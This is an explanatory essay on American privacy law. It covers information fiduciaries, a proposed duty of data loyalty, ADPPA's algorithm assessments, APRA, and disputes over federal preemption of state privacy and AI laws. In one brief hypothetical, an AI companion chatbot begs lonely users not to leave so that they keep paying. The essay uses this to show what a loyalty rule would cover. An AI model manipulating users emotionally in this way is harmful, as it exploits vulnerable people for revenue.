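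Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, criticized a proposal by Jack Balkin of Yale to treat online companies as "information fiduciaries", with duties to their users similar to those of doctors and lawyers. In a passage quoted in Andrew Tuch's *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), they argued that the model would solve only "a small fraction of the problems" that online platforms create. They thought solving even those problems this way would undercut directors' duties to shareholders, undermine basic principles of fiduciary law, or both.

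Tuch answers that this objection rests on a partial understanding of corporate law, and that duties to users would not create an unmanageable conflict with duties to shareholders. The objection seems weaker still against the model statute, which would impose its duty on the company by law. Directors must keep the company within the law even when that reduces its profits. Khan and Pozen's doubt about how much such duties would achieve is harder to answer, because it does not depend on corporate law.

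Serwin, Richards, Hartzog and Durrie go further and argue that corporate law already contains a duty of data loyalty. Andy Serwin is a privacy lawyer at DLA Piper and a Cordell fellow. Their argument starts from how much modern companies depend on personal data. After Apple began in 2021 to require apps to ask permission before tracking people, for example, Meta told investors to expect about $10 billion less revenue in 2022.

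Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors owe duties of care and loyalty to the company. Under the 1996 *Caremark* decision, they must also make a good-faith effort to monitor the company's main legal risks. Serwin and colleagues conclude that directors of a company that depends on data must protect the company from foreseeable breaches, lawsuits and changes in privacy law.

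They acknowledge that no Delaware court has directly recognized such a duty. The closest cases they cite are about cybersecurity, and the shareholders lost them. In 2021, a court dismissed a suit against Marriott's directors over a data breach, though it called cybersecurity an increasingly central risk for boards to monitor. A similar suit over the cyberattack on the software company SolarWinds failed the next year.

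Serwin and colleagues use Delaware law to answer the objections about vagueness and hostility to business. They argue that courts have long applied loyalty duties to new circumstances, and that companies can hardly call a basic principle of corporate governance unworkable. This is some evidence that judges can handle a broad duty of loyalty. But the Delaware duty protects the company, as Serwin and colleagues stress, so it is little evidence of whether a duty to millions of users would work. The maker of the mobile game could comply with the Delaware duty and keep sending the midnight offers, provided they were legal, made money and were unlikely to provoke lawsuits or new regulation.

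## Where did they stand on algorithmic rules and on overriding state law?

Hartzog and Richards wanted a duty of loyalty to govern AI systems as well as personal data. ADPPA and APRA would instead have regulated algorithms mainly through written risk assessments and bans on discrimination.

### Section 207 and APRA's opt-out

Besides banning discriminatory uses of data, ADPPA's section 207 required large data holders to assess each year any algorithm they used in a way that posed a "consequential risk of harm". They had to describe the algorithm's design, the data that went into it, including any training data, and whether the algorithm was necessary and proportionate to its purpose. They also had to explain how they were addressing particular harms, such as harm to minors, restricted access to housing, jobs or credit, and unequal effects by race, sex, disability or political party registration.

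Another rule applied to companies of any size that knowingly built algorithms for consequential decisions about people. These companies had to evaluate an algorithm's design and training data before putting it into use. The documents required by both rules had to go to the FTC within 30 days and to Congress on request, but publishing a summary was optional.

These duties were mostly procedural. Section 207 did not stop a company from using an algorithm that remained risky, unless the algorithm discriminated. Individuals could sue over discrimination but not over a missing or careless assessment. In a 2022 post on his training company's website, TeachPrivacy, privacy scholar Daniel Solove complained that ADPPA's assessments lacked rigor and that no regulator would regularly review them. His point about review is fair for the bill's general privacy assessments, but the FTC would have received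 and studied the algorithmic ones.

APRA's April 2024 draft added a right to opt out of algorithms that make consequential decisions about people. Brody, managing attorney at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, told a House committee that this right was an improvement on earlier bills. The version prepared for the June markup dropped language on algorithms, including the opt-out right, along with the civil rights provision, a change that Eric Null called a "significant step backward", according to The Record. Fifty-five national organizations asked the committee to delay the markup.

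### Why the scholars preferred loyalty

Hartzog testified about AI before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on September 12, 2023. He called ethical principles and transparency "half-measures" without legal protections behind them, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*. Hartzog asked for duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality that companies could not negotiate away, and for bright-line rules on AI. He also warned that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether a particular system should exist. ADPPA's assessments came closest to addressing that question because they covered whether an algorithm was necessary, but the company made that judgment itself.

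After the hearing, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked in writing how to stop developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots) from exploiting users' data. Hartzog, Richards and Durrie replied on October 13 in a letter from the Cordell Institute (2023). They described the models as "hungry" for data, "leaky" in holding it, "sneaky" in gathering and using it, and "exclusory" in their consequences for consumers. They expected lawmakers to be tempted to require transparency and consent, an approach they called "doomed to fail".

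In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hartzog (2019) had already explained to the Senate Commerce Committee why consent fails. Even honest and simple requests overwhelm people when every service makes them, and the average mobile app asks for about five permissions. One person's consent can also expose someone else. When Hartzog's relatives send their DNA to a testing company, they reveal something about his genes without anyone asking him. The same problem arises with language models, because developers train them partly on text about people who have never used the product.

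The Cordell Institute group dismissed impact assessments more briefly in the letter to Hawley, writing that they "can feel wonky and feeble", while nearly everyone knows how it feels to be betrayed. This argument is about winning public support and does not show that assessments fail.

Assessments and loyalty rules also suit different problems. Suppose the maker of an AI companion app finds that lonely users keep paying if the chatbot begs them not to leave. Section 207 did not list manipulation of adults among its harms, so the company might not have mentioned it in an assessment, but a loyalty rule would address it directly. For a biased hiring algorithm, an evaluation before launch might be more useful, because rejected applicants rarely find out why. Richards and colleagues kept impact assessments in their model statute to supplement its loyalty duties, and that seems the better position.

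The letter also claims that a duty of loyalty could help plaintiffs establish standing in federal court. It argues that exploiting a relationship of trust can be a concrete injury even when the victim loses nothing else, because courts have recognized duties of loyalty for centuries. This is plausible. The letter supports it with a book on fiduciary law and a general Supreme Court decision on standing, but cites no case in which a court accepted that a technology company had caused this kind of injury.

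Hartzog, Richards and Durrie cited ADPPA as evidence that a duty of loyalty had bipartisan support. But the bill the House committee approved put data minimization under a loyalty heading and did not require companies to act in people's best interests, so it is weaker evidence than it sounds.

The group recommended the statutory language of a different bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023, a bipartisan proposal to regulate online platforms. Section 2411 would forbid a company to process personal data or design technology in a way that "substantially conflicts with the best interests of a person". The rule covers the person's data and their experience on the company's platform. It contains the general duty that ADPPA lacked and does not mention harm. The word "substantially" also excludes minor conflicts, while the model statute leaves unclear whether they count.

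Depending on the bill's definitions, Section 2411 might even protect people whose writing a developer copied from the web, because the part about personal data does not require them to have used the company's platform. That reading would stretch the scholars' theory, which bases loyalty on a relationship between the company and the person.

### What the bills would have displaced

ADPPA would have overridden state laws "covered by the provisions" of the Act. These included the comprehensive privacy laws of California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022). The bill would have preserved sixteen categories of state law, including civil rights, contract, tort and criminal law, data breach notification, and privacy rules for employees and students. States would also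 have kept their general consumer protection laws, but plaintiffs could not have used a breach of ADPPA as an element of a claim under them. California's privacy agency would have gained the power to enforce the federal law.

APRA followed the same plan, and neither bill would have saved a state law just because it was stricter.

Congress had other options. Cantwell's COPRA would have displaced only state laws that protected people less than it did. Congress could also override only state laws that directly conflict with federal law, or let a federal agency decide, as the Congressional Research Service (2025) explains. California's attorney general and nine others objected that ADPPA set a "ceiling" and would keep states from responding to new technology. ITIF called the draft's compromises on preemption and private lawsuits "poorly conceived" in its *Review of the Proposed “American Data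 Privacy and Protection Act,” Part 2* (2022), but considered the bill a blueprint for federal legislation.

### Hartzog and Richards on state power

The scholars have no known comment on either bill's preemption clause. The closest is Hartzog's testimony to the Commerce Committee in 2019, three years before ADPPA. Speaking in a personal capacity, he said that overriding state privacy rules and enforcement would have "net negative effects for privacy", and that federal law should set a minimum that states could exceed. States had pioneered breach notification and biometric privacy laws, and their attorneys general did much of the enforcement. Hartzog accepted that uniform rules would have benefits but feared that they would make later progress difficult. The committee's then chair, Wicker, later backed ADPPA, and its senior Democrat, Cantwell, later opposed it.

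Richards discussed preemption at length on September 18, 2025, before a House Judiciary subcommittee that was considering whether to block state AI laws. Earlier that year, the Senate had rejected a ten-year moratorium on such laws 99 to 1. In *Written Testimony of Professor Neil Richards*, Richards (2025) drew on research with Hartzog and Durrie but gave the opinions as his own.

Richards began by arguing that no one knows much about the harms AI will cause. AI is a group of changing technologies that Congress would struggle to define, and companies are building it into almost every computer system. A ban on state AI laws could therefore become a ban on regulating anything people do with a computer. Since some harms are certain to come, he considered it reckless to take away the states' ability to respond.

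This argument applies only partly to ADPPA and APRA. Personal data is easier to define than AI, and both bills would have replaced state laws with detailed federal rules, while the moratorium would have removed state laws without replacing them. Richards treated that difference as important. When Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, asked whether Congress had ever removed state laws without a substitute, Richards could not think of an example, according to the transcript of the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). But ADPPA also regulated algorithms, so a court might have held that it displaced state laws requiring AI assessments, which are the kind of experiments Richards was defending.

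Richards also argued from history. If Congress had barred states from regulating the internet, he wrote, websites would not have to post privacy policies and companies would not have to report data breaches. Employers could demand workers' social media passwords, and no state would have a comprehensive privacy law. Most of these examples concern privacy, so the argument applies easily to a federal privacy bill. It shows that a federal ceiling on state law would have done considerable harm in 2000. A ceiling in 2022 might have done less, because ADPPA was stronger than most of the state laws it would have replaced.

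Richards thinks poorly of many of those laws. He told the House that comprehensive privacy statutes were among the states' achievements, but less than five months later he told Vermont legislators that most of them "make the problem worse". The statements are compatible if what he values is the states' freedom to keep trying.

Richards told the House Judiciary Committee that he objected only to broad preemption of state AI laws. When Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, asked how a company could comply if 17 states imposed different tests on a single AI model, Richards agreed that it would be "very challenging". He said a sensible federal law "would be naturally preemptive" and that he had also advocated a federal privacy statute.

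The phrase "naturally preemptive" could mean several things. Richards had explained to Raskin that federal law overrides inconsistent state laws, and that Congress can also set a national standard and let states go further. Such a privacy law would be a floor, as Hartzog wanted. ADPPA and APRA would also have displaced stricter state laws that a company could have obeyed alongside the federal one.

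### Does a patchwork stifle innovation?

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued for preemption at the same hearing. He said more than a thousand AI bills were pending across the country, including almost 50 in California and nearly three times as many in New York. He thought small companies would struggle most with compliance costs, and that two large states should not set policy for everyone else. He credited federal laws of the 1990s, which included some preemption, with creating a national digital market.

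Thierer wanted Congress to override state requirements for AI audits and algorithmic impact assessments. If such rules had to exist, he preferred federal ones. Section 207 of ADPPA would have created them, so the bill was close to his position on this point.

Richards argued that law makes innovation possible because people will not use technology they do not trust. Without state privacy and security laws, he said, people would still be afraid to give Amazon their credit card details. Silicon Valley also developed with government contracts, intellectual property law and rules against deceptive trade.

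Both men relied heavily on history, which cannot settle the question. American technology companies prospered while states were regulating the internet, but they might have prospered anyway. Thierer noted that 18 of the 25 largest digital technology companies are American and only two are European, a gap he blamed on European regulation. Differences in investment, language and market size could also explain much of it.

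Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told the House Judiciary Committee that changing a privacy policy might cost a small company $6,000 in legal fees, out of about $55,000 in monthly revenue and expenses. He cited research by Engine, a group that represents startups. That is a real burden, and Richards's argument about trust does not remove it. A strong national law could also create trust, without making companies follow dozens of different state laws.

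The argument against a patchwork of state laws is weaker for privacy than for AI. Frazier's main concern was that a developer cannot afford to train a separate model for each state. A website can treat residents of different states differently at much lower cost. Frazier also accepted that states could regulate how people use AI within their borders, and Richards likewise thought states had the strongest claim to regulate its deployment.

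### Solove's objection to ADPPA

Solove applied the argument about state experiments to ADPPA. In *A Faustian Bargain*, a July 2022 TeachPrivacy post, he gave the bill a B+ but doubted that it was worth the loss of state power. He argued that if Congress had passed a privacy law in 2000, it would probably have been a version of notice and choice, without rights to delete data or rules on algorithms, and Congress would probably never have updated it. The main federal law on electronic communications privacy dates from 1986.

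Omer Tene, a lawyer at Goodwin Procter, replied on Twitter that no federal law would pass without preemption. He thought ADPPA was far stronger than California's law and pointed out that it would protect people in the other 49 states. Solove agreed that existing state laws were weak. In his second post on TeachPrivacy, he answered that the threat of new state laws, especially through California's ballot initiatives, had pushed Congress to act.

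Solove also pointed out that ADPPA would have sent individuals' lawsuits to federal court, where plaintiffs have to show a concrete injury. Illinois courts do not require proof of harm under the state's biometric law. ADPPA would have preserved that law but kept states from passing similar ones on other subjects the bill covered. That might have ruled out a state duty of loyalty that people could enforce without proving harm, like the one Richards and colleagues later proposed.

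Solove suggested that preemption should expire after five to ten years unless Congress renewed it. Companies would get a single standard for a while, and Congress would have a reason to revisit the law. He remained ambivalent about ADPPA but said he would support it if it included such a clause.

Events since 2022 have supported both men's views. Tene feared that Congress would not pass a general privacy law, and it has not. Many of the new state laws are weak, but Maryland has adopted a data minimization rule, the sort of progress Solove wanted to protect.

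### Vermont and Massachusetts

Richards (2026), again speaking for himself, testified to the Vermont General Assembly on February 4, 2026, that passing a weak privacy law was the worst option, and doing nothing the second-worst. He said a weak law would approve harmful practices while giving legislators the impression that they had solved the problem. He wanted real limits on the use of data, such as minimization and loyalty, and enforcement by both government and private lawsuits.

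ADPPA would have met only part of that standard. It had a strong general minimization rule in section 101, but its private right of action did not cover that section. Individuals could have sued over section 102, on sensitive data. The SECURE Data Act has a looser minimization rule and allows no private suits, so it is much closer to what Richards meant by a weak law. A weak federal law with broad preemption would do more damage than a weak Vermont law, because it would stop other states from passing stronger laws.

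Hartzog and Richards made a similar case for Massachusetts in a March 2026 WBUR article, *Big tech is hungry for consumer data. Mass. needs privacy legislation now*. The state Senate had unanimously passed a privacy bill the previous September, and the House was considering its own version. They said the House version would be the most protective state privacy law in the country. They expected little help from the Trump administration, whose executive order on AI called for freedom from "cumbersome regulation".

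They also dismissed most of the opposition from small businesses as really coming from big technology companies. They cited research by the economist Alessandro Acquisti that associates behavioral advertising with higher prices and lower-quality sellers. The research is a reason to doubt the benefits of targeted ads, but it does not address the legal costs Frazier described.

In the WBUR article, Hartzog and Richards wrote that opt-out rights "mean nothing" if companies can still collect and use whatever data they like, so they probably would not have valued APRA's algorithm opt-out highly. But they supported the Massachusetts House bill mainly for its minimization rule, without mentioning a duty of loyalty. They might therefore have supported APRA's minimization rule too, though perhaps not if APRA would preempt a law like the one they wanted in Massachusetts.
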